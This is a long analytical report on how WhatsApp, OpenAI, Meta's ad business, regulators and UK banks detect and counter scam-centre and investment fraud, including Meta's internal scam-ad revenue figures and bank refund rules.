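WhatsApp does see some message text when a user reports a chat, because the report includes the last few messages. These reports often come late, since a victim who still believes in the investment has no reason to complain.

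WhatsApp also warns people when it lacks the evidence for a ban. If someone outside a user's contacts adds them to an unfamiliar group, the app shows an overview of the group and silences its notifications until the user decides to stay. WhatsApp also warns users when behavioural signals suggest that someone is trying to trick them into linking their account to a scammer's device, and shows where the request came from (Meta, 2026). On Meta's Messenger, users who get a warning about a new contact can choose to have AI review recent messages for scams. A mistaken warning interrupts the user only briefly, so Meta can issue one on much weaker evidence than it would need for a ban.

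### How many accounts WhatsApp bans

WhatsApp banned over 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025, and Meta reports that it caught accounts before the centres could use them. For comparison, ThaiCERT's *Meta and 11 Countries Dismantle Southeast Asian Scam Network* (2026) gives a figure of 10.9 million scam-centre accounts on Facebook and Instagram for all of 2025.

No comparable WhatsApp total for 2026 seems to be public. According to Meta's policy page, WhatsApp bans tens of millions of accounts a month for all kinds of abuse, often without a recent user report. In 2019 it banned 2 million a month (Reisinger, 2019, *WhatsApp Bans 2 Million Fake or Abusive Accounts Each Month*). The increase could reflect better detection, more abuse or more users. In Pakistan, Meta closed 176,000 WhatsApp accounts in 2026 at the telecoms regulator's request. The accounts used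 deactivated or recycled phone numbers, which *Meta shuts down 176,000 WhatsApp accounts on PTA's request* (Dunya News, 2026) describes as a major source of fraud.

Nobody knows how many scam accounts WhatsApp missed, so none of these figures is a catch rate. Mistaken bans matter because many of the app's more than 3 billion monthly users depend on it for work. If WhatsApp bans 20 million accounts a month and 1 per cent of the bans are wrong, 200,000 people lose their accounts. In August 2026 it locked an undisclosed number of legitimate users out for up to a day while it reviewed their accounts. The company said "Sometimes we get this wrong" in a statement carried by Ammon News' *WhatsApp says it is fixing an issue that disabled several accounts* (2026).

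### If the scammers had used a local model

If the Poipet network had run an open-weight model on its own computers, it would have lost little, because most scammers whom OpenAI has caught used ChatGPT for simple tasks such as translation. WhatsApp could still have detected and banned the network's accounts, since it had found something suspicious before OpenAI did. OpenAI's check overlapped with WhatsApp's in this case, so losing it might not have let many more scams through.

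The text-message case is less clear. OpenAI and Meta shared information that helped each other investigate scammers, so the bans might have come later without OpenAI. But OpenAI's investigator saw the scripted group after receiving the text as an ordinary member of the public, and any other recipient could have reported the same thing.

The larger loss would have been knowledge of how the organisation worked. WhatsApp might have linked the Poipet accounts through shared devices, but it could not easily have learned that one was courting a widow while another was posing as the police, and it would have had no access to the ledgers of workers' debts and fines. Such records appear repeatedly in OpenAI's logs. A centre very probably in Myanmar used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory places, and some of its operators asked ChatGPT what penalties they faced if caught.

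Some signs of forced labour would have remained. Job advertisements have to be public to attract recruits, and police can find captives by raiding a compound, as they did in Ghana in October 2026. But police need an address to raid, and a model provider's records might help them find one. OpenAI passed indicators from Poipet to the authorities but mentions no resulting arrest or rescue in its account, so it is hard to know how useful the lost information would have been.

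OpenAI can also report only on scammers who used its service, so its cases would not include any who had already moved to local models. Some scammers use several tools at once. In a case from February 2026, OpenAI describes a fake dating agency in Cambodia that used both manual ChatGPT prompts and an automated chatbot to target young Indonesian men. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions a Chinese-language phishing group that asked ChatGPT how to automate more of its work with DeepSeek, whose models are open-weight.

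### Restarts and excuses

OpenAI says scam centres very often respond to a ban by starting again with a few changes. One Cambodian operation told ChatGPT to leave out the telltale long dashes.

The operation with the invented investors also had to explain to its targets why the groups had vanished. It wrote messages claiming that a competitor had falsely reported the groups, and sent one to the OpenAI investigator over WhatsApp, so it could still reach at least one person from the banned group. A target who trusts the expert may well believe the excuse, and may even feel that they have both been wronged. WhatsApp could make the excuse less convincing by telling former members why it had closed the group, although this would do more damage if WhatsApp's accusation were wrong.

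The ban still disrupted the scammers, who had to set up new groups and persuade people to move. How much it disrupted them depends largely on how easily they can get new phone numbers, so Pakistan's action against recycled numbers may do more lasting good than its modest total suggests.

### Targets who ask a chatbot

People also use ChatGPT to check whether they are being scammed. OpenAI has seen evidence of this millions of times a month, and estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. For every scam operation in its October 2025 report, OpenAI found that ChatGPT had helped someone correctly identify that scam.

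The estimate is encouraging, but it doesn't measure the balance between help and harm. OpenAI doesn't explain how it counted, and "up to" makes three the upper limit. OpenAI can count only the scam use it recognises, so the true ratio may be lower. The uses also differ in scale, since checking a text message protects one person, while one request for a script may produce a message for thousands. If scammers moved to local models and their targets stayed with ChatGPT, the ratio would improve even though no one was safer.

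However, this help does not depend on which model the scammer used. A target can paste in a message written with a model on a private computer in Poipet and get the same advice. If many people asked about similar messages, the provider could learn about a campaign without having the scammer as a customer.

A chatbot can only help people who are suspicious enough to ask it. OpenAI found that the model recognised every operation at least once, but that doesn't show how often it wrongly reassured someone. The retired teacher who trusted her adviser Claire probably wouldn't have consulted a chatbot. Messenger's warning might have reached her, because it appears when the service detects a suspicious pattern, even if the user has no doubts.

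### Companies that exchange leads

WhatsApp's lead to OpenAI involved only two companies. Broader arrangements date back at least to May 2024, when Meta, the dating company Match Group and several cryptocurrency firms, including Coinbase, formed Tech Against Scams. Fortune (2024) reported that the companies wanted to share information about romance and investment fraud.

In March 2026, eleven companies signed the *Industry Accord Against Online Scams & Fraud* (2026). According to iPhone in Canada's *Google Signs Global Pact to Combat Online Scams* (2026), Nathaniel Gleicher, who leads Meta's work against fraud, said companies had previously shared information during specific investigations and would now do so regularly. The Accord is voluntary and sets no targets or deadlines. Companies promise to share information only "as permitted by applicable law", and they ask governments to shield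 those who act in good faith from liability. The request is understandable, because a company that passes on a customer's details could break privacy law, and a mistaken tip could get an innocent person banned from several services at once.

Google lists OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the clothing company Levi Strauss among the signatories. The list includes no banks, phone networks or cryptocurrency exchanges, and neither Telegram nor TikTok is on it. Of the services used in the fake TikTok job scam, only ChatGPT and WhatsApp belong to companies that signed. The Accord also calls for stricter checks on payments than on communication, which is reasonable but also benefits companies that mostly carry messages.

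The signatories are meant to share signals such as fraudulent web addresses through the Global Signal Exchange, according to The Next Web's *Google, Meta, Amazon and 8 other tech giants sign global accord*. Oxford Information Labs, a British not-for-profit, owns and manages the exchange. In one case the exchange has published, Britain's National Crime Agency submitted 87 email addresses and four web addresses, which Google's staff used to find a cluster of linked Gmail accounts. *NCA data disrupts 50,000 fraud accounts in Google tool* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that this led to action against nearly 50,000 accounts and the discovery of more than 5,000 fake websites.

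That is roughly 550 accounts for each address submitted. The police knew which addresses were criminal, and Google had the records needed to find accounts connected to them. The same method would work against scammers who use a local model, if somebody else supplied the first addresses. Mobile Europe's *UK’s Global Signal Exchange wins UN and hyperscalers’ backing* contrasts the result with the usual practice, in which one signal leads to one takedown. But this is a single case that the exchange itself chose, so it is probably better than average.

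Police and technology companies have also met for a series of joint operations, each lasting up to a week, to trade information about scam centres.

| Operation | Target region | Accounts, pages and groups | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | South-East Asia | 59,000 | Six warrants |
| March 2026 | South-East Asia | 150,000 | 21 |
| May 2026 | South-East Asia | 1.4 million | 7 |
| October 2026 | West Africa | 3.7 million | 28 arrested or detained |

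*West African scammers targeted in joint international government-industry operation* (Starks, 2026) reports that participants called the October operation the largest so far. Police in Ghana also identified 117 people as trafficking victims. *West African scam compounds raided, more than 100 suspected trafficking victims ‘rescued’* (Martin, 2026) notes that Meta gave the same figure of 3.7 million accounts for Facebook and Instagram alone, although 15 companies took part. That is a small number for Facebook, which removed 1.1 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2025, or about 3.7 million every seven and a half hours.

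Many accounts that Meta removes have not yet deceived anybody. *3.6m 'shell pages' on Facebook, Instagram found primed for scams* (Sun, 2026) reports that in July 2026, a tip from the Singapore police led Meta to 3.64 million dormant pages ready for use in scams. Removing them early is better than waiting for victims, but scammers who keep millions of pages in reserve evidently expect to lose many of them.

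Losses would be a better measure. The IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* (2026) reports that companies in the May operation froze $3.8 million in cryptocurrency. Americans reported losing more than $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, 24 per cent more than the year before. At that rate, the frozen sum equals less than five hours of reported losses. The joint operations had barely begun by the end of 2025, so the 2026 figures will be the first to cover a full year of them.

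## Scam advertising on Facebook and Instagram

Banning a scam centre's WhatsApp account costs Meta almost nothing because the account brings in no money, but Meta gives up revenue when it bans a fraudster who buys advertisements on Facebook or Instagram. Scam advertising therefore shows whether a company that can detect fraud will act on it when doing so reduces its revenue.

The best evidence comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters described in November and December 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the prize-winning stories. The documents cover scam ads in general, whether or not they were made with AI. They contain a lot about what Meta does once it suspects an advertiser of fraud, but little about whether it can recognise a machine-written ad.

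### Ten per cent of revenue

Late in 2024 Meta projected that about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams, illegal casinos and banned goods such as some medical products. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the company had later arrived at a lower figure, but declined to give it. The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads* reports that in March 2026 another Meta executive, asked whether the company tracks revenue from ads it later identifies as scams, gave no figure and called the 10 per cent estimate misleading.

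In December 2024, Meta staff also made a narrower estimate that covered only "higher risk" scam ads, those with clear signs of fraud. They estimated that users saw these ads 15 billion times a day and that Meta earned about $7 billion a year from them. These figures imply that fraudsters paid an average of about $1.28 per thousand views.

Stone replied that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025. Meta (2026) says it removed over 159 million in the whole year, 92 per cent of them before anyone reported them. The 92 per cent covers only the ads that Meta removed, so it doesn't measure the share of all scam ads that Meta caught. Readers also can't subtract 159 million ads from 15 billion daily showings, because Meta may have removed some ads before anyone saw them and others after a month.

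The fall in user reports is better evidence, because it reflects what reached people, but it also depends on whether people think reporting is worth the trouble. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of them. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta estimates that violent content still made up 0.15 to 0.16 per cent of views on Facebook. A similar figure for scam ads would settle much of the dispute, but on scams Meta repeats the number of removals and promises fuller data later.

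### A ban at 95 per cent certainty

Meta's automated systems estimate how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only if that estimate is at least 95 per cent. If the systems score 1,000 advertisers at 90 per cent and the scores are correct, about 900 of them are fraudsters and 100 are honest. The rule bans none of them, so about 900 fraudsters keep advertising to avoid banning 100 honest firms.

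| Score | Fraudsters among 1,000 advertisers | Honest firms among them | Banned under a 95% rule | Fraudsters per honest firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 980 | 20 | All | 49 |
| 95% | 950 | 50 | All | 19 |
| 90% | 900 | 100 | None | 9 |
| 75% | 750 | 250 | None | 3 |

The threshold implies that wrongly banning one honest firm is as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in business. There is some case for this, because a ban can ruin a small shop that finds its customers on Facebook, and the scores may be less accurate than they look. But Meta could also pause an advertiser's ads until the advertiser proves its identity. A short pause, like Messenger's scam warnings, needs much weaker evidence than a ban.

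The platform's own revenue can also push the threshold up. Let p be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, H the part of a fraudster's harm that falls on the platform, C what it costs the platform to ban an honest firm, and R the revenue it loses by banning either. A ban then pays for the platform if

p·H > (1 − p)·C + R.

In an invented example, H and C are both $10,000. If the advertiser brings in no revenue, the platform gains from banning anyone more than 50 per cent likely to be a scammer. If the advertiser brings in $8,000, the threshold rises to 90 per cent, although the harm to victims is the same. If a new law then made the platform bear $50,000 of the harm, the threshold would fall to 30 per cent. Seven in ten of the advertisers just above that threshold would be honest, so liability can also make a platform too quick to ban.

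Meta considered revenue when deciding how to act against suspicious advertisers. According to the documents, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted them could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15 per cent of total revenue, or about $135 million, including revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's targets give his account some support. The company planned to reduce the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1 per cent in 2024 to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025, which would be hard to do within the 0.15 per cent limit unless other advertisers bought nearly all the freed ad space. Still, the manager in charge told staff to be cautious because of "specific revenue guardrails".

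Meta also gave bigger advertisers more chances. It blocked small advertisers only after they had collected at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. Some of the difference may be fair, because a firm that runs thousands of ads will break more rules by accident. But it is harder to attribute Meta's tolerance of 500 strikes to uncertainty about what the firm is doing.

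### Higher prices for suspects

Meta sells advertising space by auction. If it thinks an advertiser is probably a scammer but is not certain enough to ban them, it charges them more to win. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

Those results are plausible, but the method lets some scammers keep advertising. Suppose a shoe shop bids $4 for a thousand showings and Meta halves a suspected scammer's competing bid. The suspect must bid more than $8 to win. A fraudster who expects to make $6 from a thousand showings drops out, while one who expects to make $20 stays and pays Meta more than before. The penalty therefore removes the least profitable scams first, and those that remain may be the ones that take the most from each victim.

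Beijing Tengze Technology, one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers worldwide, was one customer that Meta charged more as a penalty. Meta had found in 2024 that more than half of the company's ads broke Meta's rules against deceptive practices. It later cut ties with the company. Reuters reporters who went to the company's listed address, nearly two hours from Beijing, found a residential street with no such address.

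### The team that halved banned ads from China

China blocks Facebook and Instagram at home but allows Chinese companies to advertise on them abroad. Meta earned $18.4 billion from those companies in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19 per cent of its Chinese revenue came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It set up a special team, which reduced the share to 9 per cent in the second half of the year.

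Meta then asked the team to pause "As a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive), according to a document from late 2024. Meta disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies. By mid-2025 the banned share was back at about 16 per cent. At 2024 revenue, the difference between 9 and 16 per cent is about $1.3 billion a year.

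Stone replied that the team was always meant to be temporary. He said Zuckerberg did not order its disbanding and had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China. Stone also said Meta's systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners in 18 months, usually before users saw them.

This is the strongest evidence in the documents that detection was not the main obstacle. It is weaker than a controlled experiment, because Meta changed several things at once and the total volume of Chinese advertising was growing. But the team could not have halved the banned share in six months without being able to find many of the ads, and scammers are unlikely to have become harder to catch just as the team stopped work.

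Part of the problem was that when Meta's systems flagged an ad from a large agency, the ad stayed up until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. In May 2025 staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month, with more than three quarters of the spending from accounts with this protection. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, and a colleague replied that "the revenue impact is too high". Staff instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month. Meta told Reuters that the figures were not final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts.

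In *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025), Rob Leathern, who used to run Meta's business integrity work, suggests a simpler rule. Meta could measure how often each agency's ads break the rules, whoever or whatever wrote them, and drop agencies whose violation rate exceeds a set limit.

### Deepfake ads and Meta's own tools

In 2024 the research firm Fenimore Harper documented an investment scam that used deepfakes of Keir Starmer, the British prime minister. The fraudsters spent over £21,000 on more than 250 Meta ads in one month, according to Cavaglieri's *Leaked Meta documents predicted 10% of its revenue came from scam ads*. No matter how they made the videos, they had to upload each one to Meta, pay to run it and specify its audience.

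A deepfake of a prime minister should be one of the easier scams to catch, since Meta can compare the face with real pictures and prime ministers do not sell investments. Meta says it now uses AI to look for impersonated celebrities and links to pages that mimic legitimate ones. Its rules have sometimes been a greater obstacle than its technology. In April 2025 Meta staff found $250,000 of cryptocurrency scam ads from an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister, and noted that current policies would not flag it. Meta said it removed the ads for other reasons. When Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff decided only 23 per cent broke the company's rules.

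Meta also supplies AI tools to its advertisers, so it can be both the model's provider and the intermediary. In November 2025 Horwitz tested this with ads that promised a weekly return of 10 per cent, or more than 14,000 per cent a year. He told three resellers that he wanted to run banned ads, and all three rented him accounts for $30 or less plus a commission. Meta's software then offered him ten variants with AI-generated people, one of which included the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" He declined them. His own version ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 people.

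Meta could see the false promise both when its software rewrote the ad and when it published the ad, but neither check stopped the man, who was using his real name. These checks are usually considered the job of different companies.

### Checking who the advertiser is

To buy most kinds of ad on Facebook, a person needs only a user account, with a name and birthdate that Meta may not have checked, so a banned fraudster can return under another name. Advertiser verification makes this harder by requiring proof of identity before any ads run. However, consultants Meta hired found that scammers in China use AI to produce false documents for these checks.

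Meta's staff agreed that verifying all advertisers would reduce scams, and thought the company could introduce verification in any country within six weeks. They estimated that it would cost about $2 billion worldwide, and that Meta could also lose up to 4.8 per cent of its revenue by blocking unverified advertisers. Meta decided to accept universal verification only where the law required it. Stone disputed that the company stalls regulators and called verification "not a silver bullet".

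Taiwan first required platforms to verify financial advertisers. In 2024, after Meta had failed to satisfy regulators, Taiwan extended the rule to all advertisers. Meta's staff understood that the fine would be $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. At $1.28 per thousand showings, an ad would have to appear about 140 million times to earn that much, or six times for every person in Taiwan. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profit there, and the company complied.

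Meta's own tests found that verification immediately reduced scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by as much as 29 per cent. Taiwan's digital ministry reports much larger falls over about a year, of 96 per cent in investment scam ads and 94 per cent in impersonation ads. The ministry's figures cover only those two kinds of ad, and Taiwan had also begun to scan Meta's ads with its own AI system and collect reports from the public. Its figures therefore reflect what a determined government can achieve with several measures together, and Meta's 29 per cent is the better guide to the effect of verification alone.

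But much of the harm moved elsewhere. When Meta could not show an unverified advertiser's ads in Taiwan, its system showed them more often in the other countries the advertiser had chosen. Staff wrote that this would shift both the revenue and the harm. Horwitz's test is consistent with this. Meta would not let him advertise in Taiwan or Singapore but accepted his ads for the United States, Britain, the EU, India and Brazil.

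Governments also need a reliable way to measure the result. In Japan, Meta's staff identified the search terms officials were using in its public ad library, ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads they found. Staff wrote that the aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Japan did not make verification compulsory. Stone said the deletions were not misleading, because they removed the ads from Meta's platforms as well as from the library. That is true of the ads Meta found, but the searches would then have given officials too favourable a picture of the scam ads that remained.

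Meta has since expanded advertiser verification. Verified advertisers provided 55 per cent of its advertising revenue in 2024 and 70 per cent by early 2026, and the company aims for 90 per cent by the end of 2026. When The Record asked why it did not aim for 100 per cent, Meta said the rest would come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. Ten per cent of its 2024 revenue would be about $16 billion, and scammers have a strong incentive to pose as low-risk businesses.

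### American lawsuits

In the United States, Section 230 generally protects websites from liability for what their users publish. In March 2026 a federal judge in California found that the law might not cover ads improved with a platform's own AI. The judge refused to dismiss *Bouck v. Meta* under Section 230 because the investors suing Meta alleged that scammers had used its generative AI tools. The investors had clicked on ads in which Kevin O'Leary, a television investor, seemed to promote a group that shared stock tips. They then lost money on a Chinese penny stock that the scammers had talked up to sell at a profit. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, thinks the decision should alarm many company boards.

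The same judge ruled for Meta when people whose likenesses scammers had used sued over its system for spreading ads. He reasoned that the system was neutral and that only the scammers had chosen to deceive (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). Under these rulings, Meta could be liable for a scam ad that its own software improved, but would probably be immune if the scammer had written the same ad with a downloaded model.

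Victims have gained little from the March ruling so far. In July a federal judge in California dismissed two proposed class actions over Meta's AI tools and nearly $30 million in investor losses. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reports that federal securities law barred the state-law claims. A month earlier Meta won a case over fraudulent property ads, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026).

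Public authorities have now sued Meta as well. Santa Clara County in California sued in May 2026 and is seeking penalties and repayment of victims' losses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sued by California County Over 'Scam' Advertisements* (2026). In October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue. Its attorney general cites the Reuters stories in the press release *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, so the lawsuit should not count as independent confirmation of the figures. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports that Meta argued in another case that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users. A bill introduced in the Senate in February would require platforms to take reasonable steps to verify advertisers.

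### Laws that make platforms act

The European Union can already act against scam ads under the Digital Services Act, which obliges the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had breached the act. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam ads that Europeans saw billions of times, some showing AI-generated public figures claiming to have profited from an investment. The Commission faults Meta for failing to detect fake accounts that posted scam ads in bulk and for giving users poor tools to report them. It wants Meta to find out who its advertisers are and to exchange warnings with banks. Meta "firmly" rejects the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

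If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, which would have been almost $10 billion in 2024. Meta's staff had expected fines for scam ads of up to $1 billion. In November 2024 they noted that the company earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with a higher legal risk, almost certainly more than any settlement would cost. A fine near the maximum would exceed six months of that revenue, but it would change Meta's calculation only if the company expected the Commission to impose it.

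Britain has moved more slowly. One of its regulators found that Meta's services were involved in 54 per cent of payment scam losses in 2023, but the Online Safety Act's rules on fraudulent advertising were still not in force in November 2025. A government strategy published in March 2026 would give technology companies more responsibility for stopping fraud, but critics told The Record that it contained no substantial obligations. In Singapore, police traced more than 90 per cent of social media fraud victims to Facebook or Instagram. The country already requires verification and plans to extend it, partly with facial recognition to protect public figures. Australia passed a law in February 2025 that lets the government require platforms, banks and phone companies to act against scams, with fines of up to about A$50 million.

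Fines can make fraud expensive for a platform, and so can liability for victims' losses. Meta's staff calculated that such liability in Europe and Britain could cost the company as much as $9.3 billion. In November 2025 EU negotiators agreed on a limited version, under which a bank that has refunded a customer can recover the money from a platform that knew about the fraudulent content and left it up. This would give platforms a strong reason to act on warnings, but a weaker reason to look for scams that nobody has reported.

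## Fraud stopped or missed at the payment

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund many of the customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money. A missed scam therefore costs a bank money, while Meta can earn money from a scam advertisement. Banks also check the payment itself, which is the step that matters most to the fraudster, because a scammer who can't collect it gains nothing from six weeks of conversation.

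### What a bank can see

When the retired teacher sends £18,000 to the bond seller, her bank knows the amount, the time, her device and the receiving account, and can compare them with years of her past payments. Some banks also analyse how a customer types and moves around the app, which may reveal that somebody has taken over the account. A card network knows less about the customer but more about the shop, because it can compare a purchase with others made there by customers of many banks.

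The receiving bank can see signs of a mule account, whose owner passes on stolen money, sometimes without knowing it. A typical mule account may be a few weeks old, with money that arrives from strangers and leaves within the hour. Banks exchange details of the mules they find. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banks' trade association, puts the number of mules disrupted in 2025 at 12,438.

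None of these signals depends on who or what wrote Claire's messages, but AI can still weaken the bank's check indirectly. In a foreword to the UK Finance report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud detection, describe criminals opening accounts with deepfakes, by feeding a false image into the app in place of a live selfie. If this becomes common, fraudsters will be able to replace blocked mule accounts more cheaply.

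### From a score to a frozen account

A bank first scores the payment. One simple method starts with the overall odds of fraud and multiplies them by the strength of each warning sign. Suppose, with invented figures, that the odds are 1 to 10,000, that new payees are five times as common in fraudulent payments as in honest ones, and that sums far above the customer's usual range are ten times as common. A payment with both signs has odds of 50 to 10,000, or 1 to 200. If the receiving account also behaves like a mule account, which is 40 times as common in fraud, the odds rise to 1 to 5, a probability of about 17 per cent.

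Multiplying in this way assumes that the signs are independent, which isn't quite true, because people often make their largest payments to someone new, such as a solicitor. Software trained on past cases can account for such combinations. But in this example, five out of six payments with all three warning signs are legitimate. Blocking them all would stop a lot of house purchases, so a bank usually tries something milder first.

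A milder measure is Confirmation of Payee, a British service that compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account. This can expose a fraudster who poses as the teacher's solicitor and gives her different account details. It is less useful if Claire gives her the mule's real name and says that a partner firm handles the deposits.

The bank can also ask what the payment is for and show a warning about scams that involve that kind of payment. Scammers prepare their targets for this, as the bond seller did when he asked his model how to answer the teacher's doubts. In riskier cases, specialist staff phone the customer, which the industry calls "breaking the spell", according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes a programme that contacts people who seem to be losing money to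 cryptocurrency investment fraud. Of the 3,780 victims it notified in 2025, 78 per cent didn't know they were being scammed.

If doubts remain, the bank can hold the payment or refuse it. The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 let British banks delay a transfer for up to four business days when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Branch staff can also call the police. In 2025 they made 12,034 emergency calls under a scheme called the Banking Protocol, which UK Finance credits with saving customers £58.8 million. In one case, two customers had paid a roofing company £16,000 and came back to the branch to get another £15,000. Police arrested the roofers, who were waiting outside in their van. A cashier can notice that a customer is frightened, but few victims now pay in a branch. Of the 519,433 fraudulent payments that British customers authorised in 2025, only 5,289 went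 through a branch, while 410,417 went through a mobile app.

Once the money has left the victim's account, the banks have to trace it. The FBI runs a process called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain, in which its staff ask the receiving bank to freeze the money and, if it has already moved, ask the next bank too. In 2025 this process froze $679 million, or 58 per cent of the $1.16 billion at stake in 3,900 cases. These cases averaged about $300,000 each and had been reported soon enough for the FBI to try. The amount frozen was about 3 per cent of all losses reported to the FBI that year.

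A trace can also stop the next fraud. In March 2025 a home buyer in Missouri followed instructions in a false email and wired $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, which the bank froze at the FBI's request. The account's owner was also a scam victim, whom fraudsters had told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later, a city government office in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the transfer and the sending bank was able to recall it, without either bank having to judge whether the email that deceived the city looked genuine.

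### Stolen cards and persuaded customers

Banks are much better at stopping unauthorised fraud than authorised push payment fraud. In unauthorised fraud, the account holder never approved the payment, as when a thief uses a customer's card. In authorised push payment fraud, the fraudster persuades the account holder to send the money. UK Finance divides authorised push payment fraud by whether the victim meant to pay someone genuine, such as a builder whose invoice a fraudster had altered, or meant to pay the person who turned out to be the fraudster.

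| Fraud in the UK, 2025 | Stolen | Change from 2024 | Stopped | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised: cards | £594.9m | 0% | £1,333m | 3,775,687 |
| Unauthorised: online, mobile and telephone banking | £104.4m | −27% | £240m | 37,646 |
| Unauthorised: cheques | £4.1m | −49% | £107m | 795 |
| Authorised: payment diverted from a genuine payee | £139m | −13% | No figure | 26,953 |
| Authorised: payment to a dishonest payee | £437m | +35% | No figure | 221,117 |

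Fraudsters stole £1.28 billion in total, 4 per cent more than in 2024. Of this, £703.4 million was unauthorised fraud. Banks stopped another £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, or 70p of every £1 attempted. Card fraud losses were less than 6p for every £100 spent.

The 70 per cent rate is one of the few published catch rates for any downstream check, though it measures money rather than attempts. It may be a little too high, because a thief whose purchase fails can try the same card elsewhere, and the bank may count both attempts as fraud prevented. The trend still gives an idea of how fast a mature defence improves. Banks stopped about 61 per cent of attempted card fraud by value in 2016 and about 69 per cent in 2025, so the share they missed fell by about a fifth in nine years. To offset a doubling of attempts, that share would have to fall by half.

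Fraudsters have adapted by taking less from more people. The average loss when a thief uses stolen card details remotely has fallen from £300 to £132 in about a decade. Banks now often ask for a one-time passcode to approve an online purchase, and fraudsters talk customers into revealing it. A language model could help them do this, but the bank can still refuse the purchase.

UK Finance doesn't publish a total for the authorised fraud that banks prevent, perhaps partly because a bank often can't tell whether a customer who abandons a payment after a warning was about to be scammed. Losses from authorised fraud rose by 19 per cent in 2025 to £576.4 million. BioCatch, which sells the software used for the count, recorded 62 per cent more scam attempts at nine British financial institutions that year. If that count is reliable, it suggests that the banks stopped a larger share of scams.

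Name checks and warnings work best when the customer has a genuine payee in mind. That fits the fall in scams that divert such payments, from more than half of authorised losses in 2020 to just under a quarter now. In an investment scam, the customer is paying the person she means to pay, and UK Finance says such victims are likely to go ahead whatever warning they get. The first payments are often small, which makes the later ones look less unusual. The teacher's £500 trial also did this by making the bond seller a payee she had used before.

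Victims lost £221.5 million to investment scams in 2025, an average of nearly £15,000 per case over about four payments. Romance scams had the most payments per case, at almost ten. Both depend on long, warm conversations that scammers can keep up cheaply with a language model, and both reached record losses. The record losses don't prove that models caused the increase, particularly since many of these scams began a year or more before the victim reported them. But these are the frauds where the bank has the weakest evidence and the model's provider could have seen the most.

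### Making banks repay

Before October 2024, British banks refunded victims of authorised fraud under a voluntary code. In 2023 its members returned 68 per cent of what their customers lost, while other firms returned 17 per cent. The bank that received the stolen money generally paid nothing. Some small firms received a lot of it. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR* reports that in the first half of 2024, firms outside the 14 largest banking groups had fraud rates 41 times higher by value than those groups.

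The new rule makes repayment compulsory and splits the cost equally between the sending and receiving firms. It covers individuals, very small businesses and charities. The sending bank must normally repay up to £85,000 per claim within five business days, and may deduct up to £100. It can refuse customers who did not take enough care, for instance by ignoring its warnings, unless a vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves. Victims have 13 months to claim. The rule does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or most transfers between a person's own accounts.

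The teacher sent £18,500 to a mule account in Britain, so the two banks would have to return at least £18,400, or £9,200 each. Before the rule, a receiving bank that let such a payment through risked almost nothing. Now both banks have a reason to act on weak evidence. If her £18,000 payment had a 17 per cent chance of being fraudulent, each bank's expected loss would be about £1,500. Even a 1 in 200 chance would give each bank an expected loss of £45, which would justify paying for a warning screen and perhaps a phone call.

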